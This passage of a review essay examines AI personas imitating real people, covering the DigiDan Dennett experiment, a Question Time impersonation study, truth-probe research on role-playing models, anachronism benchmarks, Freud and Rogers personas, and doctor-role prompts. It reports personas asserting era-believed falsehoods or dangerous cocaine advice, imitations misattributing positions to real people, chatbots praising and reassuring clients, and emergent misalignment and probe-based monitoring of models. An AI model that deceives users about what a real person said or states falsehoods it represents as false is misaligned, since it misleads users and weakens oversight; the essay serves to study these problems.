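Readers may be unable to tell an imitation from the original even when it is not faithful to Dennett's views. The robot answer passed for Dennett's although he had just written the opposite. Readers may also spot a faithful answer because its style is wrong. Schwitzgebel now thinks that DigiDan captured Dennett's content better than his style, which had a wit that the imitation lacked, so an expert might reject a flat paragraph that Dennett would have endorsed. Dennett said that a few of the best answers were ones he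 "would sign on to without further ado".

This judgement conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on interviews captured people's communication style better than their knowledge. The difference may come from the material, since Dennett published millions of words arguing for a fairly small set of ideas. It may also come from the measures, because Schwitzgebel gave an overall impression years later.

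Asking the same question repeatedly is a simple way to expose unfaithful answers. Strasser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. A reader who saw only one of them might have found it convincing. None made the point that Dennett would probably have made, that "phenomenal consciousness" is a misleading idea even when applied to people.

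How decisive or evasive the imitation sounded also depended partly on "temperature", a setting the researchers chose that controls how often a language model picks less likely words. When they lowered it in their pilot models, they got more bland answers, some of which began with "There is no easy answer to this question".

Philosophers spend much of their time explaining views they reject, and Strasser and colleagues also foresaw that a model trained on a philosopher's books might attribute those views to the philosopher. Asking the philosopher to rate their agreement with each answer would check fidelity directly, which asking readers to guess who wrote it does not. The team planned to collect agreement ratings from Dennett and from independent experts.

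Participants in the GPT-3 experiment were judging authorship, so they might have picked out Dennett by a turn of phrase, or missed him because he had changed his mind, without assessing an argument. Yet *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still cites the experiment as showing that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, especially for non-specialists.

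### What Dennett thought, and what became of DigiDan

Dennett was impressed by some of the answers but alarmed by the technology. He called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist", said that copyright law did not come close to addressing its dangers, and wanted laws against some uses of such systems. He went further in a May 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, calling for a ban on creating AI systems that pass for human, which he described as "counterfeit people".

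Drawing on Dennett's memoir, the philosopher John Danaher suggests on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions that the experience with DigiDan may have contributed to this unease. Dennett still kept cooperating with the project. He discussed using DigiDan to find passages in his work, a much more modest role than speaking for him.

Dennett had also set limits on DigiDan, and the researchers had agreed to publish none of its answers without his consent. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, add that no third party would get access to the model and that it would not outlive him. Dennett died on 19 April 2024 (Daily Nous, 2024), and the team deleted the model as agreed. DigiDan was therefore never used to speak as Dennett after his death, and nobody can now test it with new questions.

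### Newer imitations

GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards. A current model would probably give fewer nonsensical answers, so the experts would have fewer that were easy to rule out. It might not be better at choosing between a philosopher's early and late views, although a developer could now give it Dennett's writings with their dates.

*IMPersona* (2025) used newer models in a harder test, with live conversation and judges who knew the person to varying degrees. The researchers built imitations of private individuals from their text messages, and participants chatted with one for three minutes before judging whether it was real. The best fine-tuned version, which could also look up stored memories, passed as the person in 44 percent of conversations, compared with 25 percent for the best version that used prompting alone. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) concludes from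 this that giving a model examples in a prompt does not work well for imitating style, even with large models. The topics in *IMPersona* included whether a hot dog is a sandwich, so the test measured manner and shared memories more than expert opinion.

Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's, has since built a replica of him called e-Schwitz. Sharma argues that developers have to trade fidelity against novelty, because a perfectly faithful replica could only quote, while a very inventive one would lose what is distinctive about the thinker. Sharma compares a good replica to a restaurant guide that suggests new places similar to the ones a diner already likes. This aim is sensible, but DigiDan's answer about robots was so persuasive because it was similar to Dennett's past opinions.

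### Question Time

Participants in the Dennett experiment were told that most of the answers came from a machine. People who come across an invented statement in ordinary life usually get no such warning. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, tested what happens without a warning. They used material from *Question Time*, a BBC television programme on which politicians, journalists and other public figures answer an audience's questions.

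The researchers took 520 answers by 112 speakers from programmes broadcast in 2020 and 2021, and had GPT-4 Turbo write a rival answer to each. This model was also old by the time the study appeared in July 2026, and the survey dates from June 2024. The researchers did no fine-tuning. They told the model that it was an expert at mimicking people in debates and asked for about 200 words in a conversational tone. As background, they gave it the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article.

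A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated the answers on five-point scales for authenticity (how likely it was that the named speaker had given the answer), relevance (how well it addressed the question) and coherence (how logically it flowed). One group saw one answer at a time, another saw the real and imitated answers side by side, and a third saw one answer with a short biography of the speaker. The respondents believed that all the answers came from the programme.

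On average, they rated the imitations higher on all three qualities. The table shows the size of this advantage, on a measure where 0 means neither kind of answer was favoured and 1 means every difference favoured the imitation.

| What respondents saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer with a biography | 0.25 | Not asked | Not asked |

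The advantage in authenticity was much smaller, but still present, when people could compare the answers directly. Two people rating the same answer also agreed only modestly.

### How an imitation can seem more authentic than the original

Respondents could rate an imitation as more authentic than the real person's answers because they had no recording to check and could only judge whether an answer sounded like something the named person would say. A real answer can fail that test if the speaker rambles, dodges the question or takes an unexpected position.

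Herbold and colleagues found that neither length nor spelling errors explained the result. Polish is harder to rule out, because the panellists were speaking live on national television while the model was producing written prose. The model's answers had a more varied vocabulary and more abstract nouns, and hardly ever included phrases such as "I think". These features might have looked suspicious in a transcript of live speech, but only seven respondents commented that the coherence had made them suspect AI. A fairer comparison would use something the politician had written, or an edited version of the spoken answer.

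The imitations' directness probably helped too. The researchers examined 50 pairs of answers that respondents had judged to differ in content. In 14 of them only the imitation addressed the question, and in two only the real speaker did. The imitations also repeated far more of the question's words. This helps explain the large gap in relevance, though the study did not test how much it contributed to authenticity.

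Polish and directness can't be the whole explanation, because respondents found real answers less authentic when the researchers showed them under the name and biography of a different, randomly chosen speaker. Respondents were evidently comparing what the answer said with what they knew or had just read about the person.

This suggests that the model did well partly by matching the speaker's public image. A summary of someone's career and party is a good guide to the position that people expect from them. The Dennett experts judged in a similar way, but with more knowledge, when they chose the view he was famous for. However, if matching the public image were the main cause, the model's advantage should have been larger among respondents who were shown the biography it had worked from, but it was smaller.

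The authenticity ratings were a poor guide to what the speakers had said. Respondents judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answers, but these judgments had almost no relation to the authenticity ratings. The researchers examined 50 pairs and found 13 in which the imitation took a different position from the real speaker. They estimate that about 13 percent of all the imitations do so.

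*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes the same danger in simulated politicians. Some of the arguments its models generated supported a position the politician had not taken in the vote, yet they sounded plausible and drew on correct details from the politician's life, which can make a false attribution more convincing.

An existing detection model did better than people at telling the real *Question Time* answers from the imitations, with 89 percent accuracy. The texts therefore differed clearly, but most readers did not notice the differences or did not count them as evidence. Herbold and colleagues caution that more sophisticated imitations may fool such detectors.

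More than 85 percent of respondents thought that any use of AI in public debate should be made explicit, along with information about how the system was developed. Roughly equal groups supported regulation, opposed it or were undecided. When the researchers revealed which answers GPT-4 Turbo had written, over 90 percent kept their earlier opinions. Those who changed their minds tended to become more favourable to AI in debates and more convinced that it needed regulating.

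## Darwin and Aristotle as personas

A chatbot will normally state that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if a user asks it to speak as Aristotle, it may state the opposite. That answer is faithful to Aristotle but inaccurate. A reader who sees only the text, as the *Question Time* respondents did, cannot tell whether the persona changed what the model treats as true or only what it writes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated this question in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by examining models' internal activity.

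The researchers used Aristotle as their opening example and tested fifteen other personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta. Its weights are public, so outside researchers can read the numbers inside it, which they cannot do with the leading commercial models.

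### Two kinds of falsehood

To test whether a model shares a persona's errors, researchers need statements that are false today but the person would have accepted. In 1882, the year Darwin died, physicists generally believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, but no such substance exists. Sturgeon and colleagues call a statement like this "era-believed".

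Era-believed statements are not enough on their own, because a persona might make a model more lenient towards falsehoods of every kind. The researchers therefore compared them with era-false statements on matching topics, which are also false today but which the person would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
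|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The statement about the Sun would be era-believed for Aristotle, so each persona needs its own lists. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote 120 statements of each kind per persona, half on the person's own field and half on general knowledge of the time, and a later version of Claude audited them. The lists therefore reflect a language model's account of what Darwin believed.

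### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. To train one, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements about plain facts and recorded the numbers at each statement's last token. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separated the two groups. To score a new statement, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A higher total means the model's internal state looks more like its state when it processes true statements.

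The researchers rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. A shift of 0.05 is therefore a twentieth of the distance between the two averages. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a probe score may partly track how plausible or likely a sentence is, not just whether the persona believes it, so they also tested behaviour. They wrote a claim that people believed in the persona's era into the conversation as if the persona had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the persona stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the persona would reason from it.

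### Four ways to make a Darwin

The simplest method was a system prompt giving the character's name, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. Darwin's prompt described a careful, modest naturalist who knew nothing of DNA or Mendel's genetics. A subtler method, in-context learning, placed before the conversation up to 32 questions about the person's life with first-person answers. The model had to infer who was speaking, because this method never named the person.

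The other two methods changed the model's weights. In ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama on 300 in-character answers written by Claude Sonnet 4. In Open Character Training, they wrote a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and worldview, and DeepSeek V4 wrote answers that followed it. The researchers then trained Llama to favor those answers over its own out-of-character ones, and finally trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character.

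To check whether the model had adopted the persona, Sturgeon and colleagues asked it for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person. With a system prompt, the model answered as the character every time. After ordinary fine-tuning it did so 98.4 percent of the time, and with 32 biographical facts it did so 50.4 percent of the time. That last average varied widely by person. The model answered as the more famous people 80 to 100 percent of the time, but never as some of the obscure ones.

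A model can give the right name and birthplace without reflecting much of the person's outlook. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the character would do as ruler of the world, a judging model scored the prompted personas 59 out of 100 for staying in character and the fine-tuned ones 87.

### What changed inside the model

A system prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including true ones. For all fifteen personas, it lowered them much less for falsehoods that people believed in the person's era than for claims considered false even then. The model's internal state therefore partly reflected the person's worldview, but the probe still did not group claims such as the existence of the aether with true statements.

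In-context facts had a similar but weaker effect, and about three quarters of it remained when the researchers swapped in facts from the other personas' lives. Facts about anyone from the past seem to make a model somewhat more accepting of old beliefs.

The table gives the results for the two training methods on Llama. The last row is a comparison with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads it to endorse harmful views on unrelated subjects. The model in that row was trained on bad medical advice. The researchers tested it on different falsehoods from the other models, and its probe figure comes from statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

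| Training | Movement towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a persona that sounded right but backed down easily. Prompted personas stood by their errors even less often. Fine-tuned personas defended 64.9 percent of the true statements that the person would have accepted, but only 14.2 percent of the falsehoods believed in the person's era and 0.5 percent of those rejected at the time. A Victorian scientist would not have divided claims this way, because natural selection was far more controversial in 1882 than the aether.

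After ordinary fine-tuning, false claims that people of the era believed averaged 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for truths of the same era. The model places these false claims somewhat nearer to false than to true, as it did before the training, but doesn't flatly reject them. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the ideas sound sensible and many old books assert them.

The figure of 0.124 for Open Character Training also needs care because it comes from layer 30 of the model. Sturgeon and colleagues report that at layers 24 to 30 the original probe could not distinguish true statements from false ones in chat format. At layer 56, where it ranked a true statement above a false one 92 percent of the time, era-believed claims gained 0.201 relative to matched falsehoods. Reading the same layer with the original model's probe reduced the gain to 0.04, and recalibrating that probe raised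 it to 0.39.

Every version of the measurement shows a shift in the same direction, and the change in behaviour is large, so the deeper training very probably altered how the model represents these claims, but by how much is uncertain. Emergent misalignment training moved the probe reading more than twice as far as the headline figure for character training, yet the character-trained personas defended their claims slightly more often. This is a further reason not to infer the size of the change in representation from the change in behaviour, or the reverse.

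### What the user sees

In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, their fine-tuned Darwin states that the aether pervades all of space and carries light. After the stock challenge, it replies that it is "no physicist" and "ought not to have spoken with such certainty". But the experts of 1882 did not disagree about the aether, and the real Darwin might well have asked which experts the user had in mind. The persona withdraws a claim that Darwin's contemporaries accepted, and it imitates his modesty so well that a user would have no reason to suspect modern knowledge was involved.

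A model prompted to speak as Darwin can assert in confident Victorian prose that the aether exists, even when its internal state represents the claim as closer to false. Readers cannot detect this mismatch from the wording. This error about light is harmless enough, but the same kind of error in an answer about medicine might be harmful.

Challenging the persona is a poor way to find out whether a claim is true. The fine-tuned personas failed to stand by about a third of the true statements too, so backing down doesn't show that the original claim was wrong. The test used only one stock challenge and one reply, and a user who argued longer might get a different result.

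Open Character Training gives a steadier Darwin, who maintains that the aether exists and usually reasons from it. He also denies modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model does. This Darwin would suit a history class studying how Victorians thought. A student who wants to know how light travels would be worse off with him than with the prompted version, because he is more likely to repeat the error when questioned.

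The simplest check is to ask the same question without the persona. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses this idea to define a model's "default belief" as the stance the ordinary assistant takes consistently across five attempts when it has no incentive to lie. If a prompt created the Darwin persona, a user can open a new conversation with the same chatbot and see whether the answer changes. If the persona comes from deeper training, the underlying model has changed too, so a different chatbot would be a better choice.

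Developers could do that check for the user and add the correction in an out-of-character note, as SchoolAI did for Anne Frank. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model that wrote the error can also write the correction.

### Could a probe warn the user?

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a developer could run a truth probe during the conversation to flag any statement the model represents as false. The researchers replayed a scripted conversation to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. In the script, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

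After the conversation, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its answers to general science questions hardly changed. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A science fiction story that the model had supposedly written had much less effect.

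This need not contradict the finding that a persona prompt barely moves the probe, because the experiments measured different situations. Sturgeon and colleagues scored isolated statements under a persona, while Lampinen and colleagues scored answers after several turns in which the model had apparently produced arguments for the position. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as a sign of role-play, not a lasting change in the model's knowledge. They tried only a small number of conversations. Still, a probe that works on the first question to a Darwin persona could fail after the persona has been explaining the aether for ten minutes, when a user would most need the warning.

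### Knowing what came after

A persona can also fail by using knowledge its character could not have had, as when a Lee Harvey Oswald persona expressed love for a 2002 video game. Early tests for this error used novels, whose plots have a clear order of events. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) set fourteen characters at particular moments in series such as *Harry Potter* and asked them about later events. A first-year Harry, for example, should respond with confusion when asked about his wife.

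The instructions told the model not to mention the future, but GPT-4o complied on only 46 percent of such questions. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 46.5 to 33.5 percent when it could retrieve passages from the whole series, and reached only 50 percent when the search was limited to earlier passages.

A separate checking step helped far more. Before the character replied, the same model identified when the event in the question took place and added a warning to the prompt if it was in the character's future. This raised GPT-4o's score to about 95 percent. The judging model rated the resulting answers slightly lower for personality, partly because a character who keeps saying it doesn't know has less chance to show any. Danish museum visitors made a similar complaint about the worker persona who kept saying he didn't know.

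In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied the question with real people. They had models speak as 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked who was president of the United States at various times. When the date was after the person's death, a small Llama model declined to answer 18.7 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 percent. Two other models almost never declined. Some replies declined and then answered anyway. For example, a model speaking as Marie Curie said it didn't know the 46th president, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

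The prompt in this study only named the character and asked for an answer, with no instruction to stay within the person's lifetime. Bai and colleagues accept that some users may want a character who can discuss the present. More worryingly, three of the four models got about 8 percent of their answers wrong when given a persona, though all four had answered every question correctly without one. Accuracy also fell when the character was a living person. Presidents have nothing to do with Marie Curie's outlook, so these errors did not make the persona more faithful.

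The refusals also increased gradually around the year of death, though they should have begun abruptly. Probes showed that the Llama model had no precise internal record of whether a character was alive in a given year. A persona told only that it is Curie may therefore have no firm date at which to stop answering.

### What newer models still give away

Newer models mostly avoid the crudest anachronisms. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested forty real and fictional characters from five cultural regions with pairs of questions. They might ask a Shakespeare persona whether it knows what a smartphone is and, in a separate run, what it usually does when its smartphone battery dies. The second question had five possible answers, one of which was to decline.

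The table shows how often a model correctly denied that the character knew about something and then answered a question about it anyway. The right-hand column covers modern people and fictional characters the persona could not have heard of.

| Model | Modern things and ideas | Modern people and characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |

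When playing Shakespeare, GPT-5.5 rarely claimed to own a smartphone but readily named the man who taught chess to Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*. Han and colleagues suggest that specific facts about named individuals are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording may also matter, because the question about Harmon has a correct answer that the model may simply pick in a multiple-choice test, while the one about Shakespeare's phone habits does not. People rarely talk to a persona in multiple-choice questions, so the rates could be quite different in ordinary conversation.

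In most of these cases the model had already shown that it could recognise the limit, but it failed to apply the limit when a question didn't mention it. Underwood and colleagues found something similar with writing from the past. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could usually tell that their own poor answers were weak when shown better ones alongside. Both findings favour having the model check a draft against the persona's dates before the user sees it.

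Some researchers have tried stricter instructions instead. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model its memory ends on the last day of a chosen year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested similar prompts on three kinds of later information and reports both potential and limitations. It focuses mainly on forecasting, where predictions look better than they are if the model has already learned the outcome.

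A model trained from scratch on old text, like Talkie, has no later facts to leak. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a much smaller one trained only on literature, parliamentary records and periodicals from 1800 to 1875, a span that covers most of Darwin's life. The model has no modern definition of a telephone or a computer, so when a user mentions one, it builds an answer from the ideas of its period. It also keeps that period's prejudices about empire and gender, which its makers count as honesty towards the archive. A persona built on such a model could not add an out-of-character note correcting what it said about the aether, because its training text contained no later physics.

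## Freud and Rogers as advisers

A Freud persona that repeats what Freud believed about cocaine can do a lot of harm, unlike a Darwin persona that believes in the aether. A user who feels tired and low might ask the Freud persona whether the drug would help. Freud recommended cocaine for both complaints in print, though in later life he preferred not to discuss it.

### What Freud published and what he took back

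In the spring of 1884 Freud was a 28-year-old neurologist in Vienna, short of money and prone to low moods and fatigue. He had read that cocaine helped Bavarian soldiers endure their manoeuvres, so he ordered some and tried it. Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, notes that Freud was still planning to buy the drug on 21 April and had finished his essay about it by 18 June.

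In that essay, *Über Coca* (1884), Freud proposed cocaine as a stimulant and as a treatment for indigestion, wasting diseases, asthma, and withdrawal from morphine and alcohol. He called coca a stronger and less harmful stimulant than alcohol and thought that only its price prevented large-scale use. In the English version that Brecher quotes, he reported "absolutely no craving for the further use of cocaine", even after repeated doses.

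Freud's evidence for cocaine was thin. He had taken the drug about a dozen times and had watched one man come off morphine with its help. The rest of his case for treating morphine addiction with it rested on about sixteen reports of cures, found mostly in the *Detroit Therapeutic Gazette*. Caroff and Berkowitz (2022), in *A magic bullet for the mind*, list this journal among the publications that the drug company Parke, Davis sponsored while it was promoting cocaine. In an enlarged 1885 reprint of his paper, Freud added that injections under the skin were quite harmless and that no dose seemed to be fatal to humans.

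Freud's remark about craving may have honestly described his own experience, since he took small doses of cocaine from time to time and apparently stopped without difficulty. But within a year, his friend Ernst von Fleischl-Marxow, whom he treated for morphine addiction, was taking a gram of cocaine a day, twenty times Freud's usual dose. Fleischl-Marxow later felt white snakes creeping over his skin. Freud wrote privately in June 1885 that the doses had greatly harmed his friend. According to The New York Review of Books, he continued to present the treatment in print as a major success until 1887.

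Freud partly retreated in his last paper on cocaine, in 1887. Hirschmüller notes in a study of the cocaine papers that Freud admitted the drug had lost its value for morphine addicts. Caroff and Berkowitz add that he now blamed the addicts themselves and injections, which he had earlier defended, but still maintained that swallowing cocaine was perfectly safe. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900) he analysed two of his own dreams that touched on the affair, and in letters of 1908 and 1916 he acknowledged that cocaine causes paranoia, but he otherwise avoided the subject.

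### Three answers to the same question

A Freud persona set in 1884 would recommend a small oral dose of cocaine to a tired user and promise that no craving would follow. A persona set in 1916 could reasonably warn that cocaine causes paranoia, but anything it said about regret would be guesswork.

The third possibility is that the persona gives modern advice in Freud's voice. It would explain that cocaine is addictive and can cause psychosis, and that lasting fatigue is a reason to see a doctor. It might add that cocaine is still used medically as a local anaesthetic for the eyes, nose and throat, which *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* confirms. Freud foresaw more uses of this kind at the end of his essay.

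The scores below are rough judgements based on the historical record.

| Answer | Fidelity | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freud in 1884 recommends cocaine | High: he published this advice | Low: he was wrong about craving and harm | Dangerous |
| Freud in 1916 warns of paranoia | Medium: his letters support the warning but little else | Medium: true, but it omits addiction | Fairly safe |
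| Modern advice in Freud's voice | Low: he never gave it | High | Safest |

Setting a Freud persona later in his life does not always make its advice safer. A faithful persona set in 1887 would tell users to swallow cocaine rather than inject it. It would also be hard to argue with, unlike the prompted personas that Sturgeon and colleagues challenged, because Freud defended cocaine for two years after experts began attacking it in 1885.

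Giving the persona Freud's own writings could make the problem worse. Retrieval can help a museum persona get its dates right, but a search of Freud's works for cocaine and fatigue would find pages of praise and little about his second thoughts, because he mainly kept quiet about his mistake. Those second thoughts are in a few letters and in his analysis of two dreams, which don't discuss at length whether a tired person should take the drug.

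A current commercial model would probably give the third answer, because its safety training discourages it from recommending illegal drugs. The user would be safe but would learn something false about Freud, much as users of the Henry Ford persona were shown a Ford who was sorry. The user would also trust the persona more than they should. Someone who gets sensible advice about cocaine from "Freud" has more reason to believe the next answer, which may be about their marriage and may draw on what the real Freud thought about women.

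No single reply in Freud's voice does well on all three measures, because his documented advice is dangerous. A developer can quote his 1884 opinion of cocaine, with the date, and give present-day advice outside the character, as SchoolAI did when it corrected its Anne Frank persona. If the user seems to want the drug rather than a history lesson, the present-day advice should come first.

### A Freud chat page and its notice

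In July 2025 the Japanese website LinguaPorta offered conversations with a Freud persona under the title *Timeless Dialogue with Sigmund Freud*. The persona greeted the visitor as "dear friend" and introduced itself as "the renowned psychoanalyst", much as an encyclopedia would describe Freud. It then offered to help the visitor explore the depths of their mind.

A notice on the page states that responses "may include speculation or creative elements". A second line gives the app's expiry date, which was then 31 December 2025, and allows for an extension.

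The first notice discloses that the model invents material, but it doesn't cover the cocaine problem. If the persona repeated Freud's 1884 advice, the model would not be speculating or creating anything, because Freud really gave that advice. The page doesn't warn users that his real opinions may be medically wrong or tell them not to rely on the answers for their health, even though the greeting offers personal help. A better notice would say that the persona may repeat medical beliefs from Freud's time and name somewhere to go for treatment.

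### Rogers and the habit of giving advice

Carl Rogers poses a different problem, because he tried not to direct his clients. He thought people could find their own way forward if a therapist listened closely and reflected back what they seemed to feel. He also recorded sessions, so researchers can compare an imitation with what he said to real clients. In a well-known film from the 1960s, a divorced woman called Gloria presses him on what to tell her young daughter about the men in her life. He helps her explore her feelings but doesn't decide for her.

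A researcher could test a Rogers persona by giving it the transcript of one of his sessions up to a client's remark, then comparing its reply with what Rogers said. Less famous recordings would make a fairer test than the Gloria session, because the model may have learned that transcript in training.

A study of ordinary chatbots suggests where a Freud or Rogers persona would go wrong. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two sets of messages from imaginary clients. One client had a relationship problem involving both partners' parents. The other described depression and social anxiety and eventually mentioned suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to each message, and chatbots including ChatGPT, Replika and Pi answered the same messages. Two raters recorded which techniques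 each reply used.

| Average per participant | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Praised something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots wrote more than three times as much as the therapists, which may partly explain why they made more suggestions, but length cannot explain why they asked for detail only about half as often. The therapists also weren't trying to work like Rogers. He would probably have made fewer than three suggestions, so a typical chatbot may differ from him more than the table shows.

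The study was small, and it tested chatbots as they were in May 2024. The clients' messages were also fixed in advance, so a client never objected to bad advice or opened up after a good question.

Older models behaved the same way. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to act as professional therapists. The models wrote single replies within transcripts of real therapy sessions and held whole conversations with simulated clients. An automatic classifier then sorted their responses into thirteen techniques, such as reflecting an emotion or proposing a solution.

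When clients shared their feelings, the models tended to offer solutions, as human therapists did in low-quality sessions. But the models reflected clients' needs and strengths more than those therapists did. The detailed counts are rough because the classifier that identified techniques was fairly weak, scoring 57.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed techniques and false alarms. The study's standard for good therapy came mainly from motivational interviewing, which, like Rogers's method, depends on reflective listening.

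Chiu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that makes chatbots helpful, because one of its main aims is to help users solve tasks and to offer advice. Naming Rogers in the prompt makes warm, reflective language more likely, but the chatbot would still tend to give advice because of this training. Its reply could easily open by acknowledging the user's loneliness and end with five tips for meeting people.

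Much of the text about Rogers in a model's training data probably explains his theory, so the persona may lecture the user on unconditional positive regard when Rogers himself would simply have listened.

ELIZA's therapist script was better at this one thing, because it had no advice to offer.

When Chiu and colleagues told the models to focus less on solutions, GPT-4's behaviour improved, but the effect on the other three was inconsistent. Newer models generally follow instructions more closely, so a carefully written Rogers prompt would probably work better now, at least early in a conversation. The prompt would need to limit both advice and the length of replies, and give examples of what to do when the user asks outright for an opinion.

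Some users will find a faithful Rogers persona frustrating. A person who wants to know whether to leave a job may not want to hear that they sound torn about it. This frustration comes with choosing Rogers, and a developer who avoids it by letting the persona give advice should consider taking his name off the product.

In an emergency, though, imitating the expert faithfully can be unsafe. Someone who mentions suicide needs to be told immediately where to get help, and a persona that only reflected their despair could leave them in danger. Scholich and colleagues concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unsuitable for mental health conversations, particularly in a crisis, so handing the conversation back to the ordinary assistant isn't enough. The developer needs a separate procedure that puts the user in touch with a person.

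### Does a doctor's title make a model more accurate?

A developer might hope that an eminent clinician's name would at least make the model better at medicine. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this idea by naming a profession or rank in the prompt.

In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) gave six models seven doctor roles, including medical student, surgeon and expert doctor, and tested them on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. In most comparisons, the roles did not significantly change accuracy compared with a plain request to answer the question. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4o scored 80.2 percent as a medical student and 78.2 percent as an expert doctor. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 89.4 and 89.8 percent in the same two roles.

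In three smaller models, the researchers also identified the internal units that responded most strongly to each role, switched them off and measured how much accuracy fell. The loss was about the same for every role, and it hardly changed when they switched off one role's units while the model was playing another. Liang and colleagues conclude that the roles changed the models' wording but not their reasoning. The exam results fit this conclusion, though a multiple-choice exam reveals little about some differences between a student and a senior doctor, such as knowing what to ask the patient next.

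Some small models answer less accurately when given a role. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five models that can run on an ordinary computer, using five wordings of 200 questions from each of three medical datasets. On the licensing exam questions, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini got 48.0 percent right when given only the question and the options, and 26.5 percent when told to answer as a practising physician.

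That drop amounts to 43 of the 200 questions, but some of it may not reflect lost medical knowledge. The models could write at most ten tokens, so one that began in character might have reached the limit before naming an option. Phi-3 Mini failed to give a valid answer about 105 times across the five wordings, and Hariprasad notes that these failures seemed to depend on the wording. If many of them came from the physician prompt, they could explain much of the drop.

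Hariprasad also writes that role-play consistently lowered accuracy across all the models and datasets, but the detailed results are more mixed. Llama 3.2 scored 65.0 percent on questions about research abstracts when playing a physician, its best result from the five wordings.

In the most useful of these studies, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models on many kinds of task, using expert personas for fields such as mathematics, writing and the humanities. On a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with the shortest description of the expert and 66.3 percent with a long one.

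The personas did better on open-ended tasks, where another model marked the answers out of ten. Long persona descriptions raised the average mark by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering questions, and also raised the marks for writing. They lowered the average mark by 0.65 for coding and by 0.20 for the humanities.

In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least three with two dice when it had no persona, but got it wrong when it answered as a mathematics expert.

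Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt shifts the model towards following instructions, which helps with tone and format but interferes with recalling facts. They think the science persona scored higher because the marking model favoured the way its answers were organised, not because the answers showed more knowledge. If so, a persona can make an answer look more expert without improving its content, and a patient who cannot check the facts may well judge the answer by its presentation.

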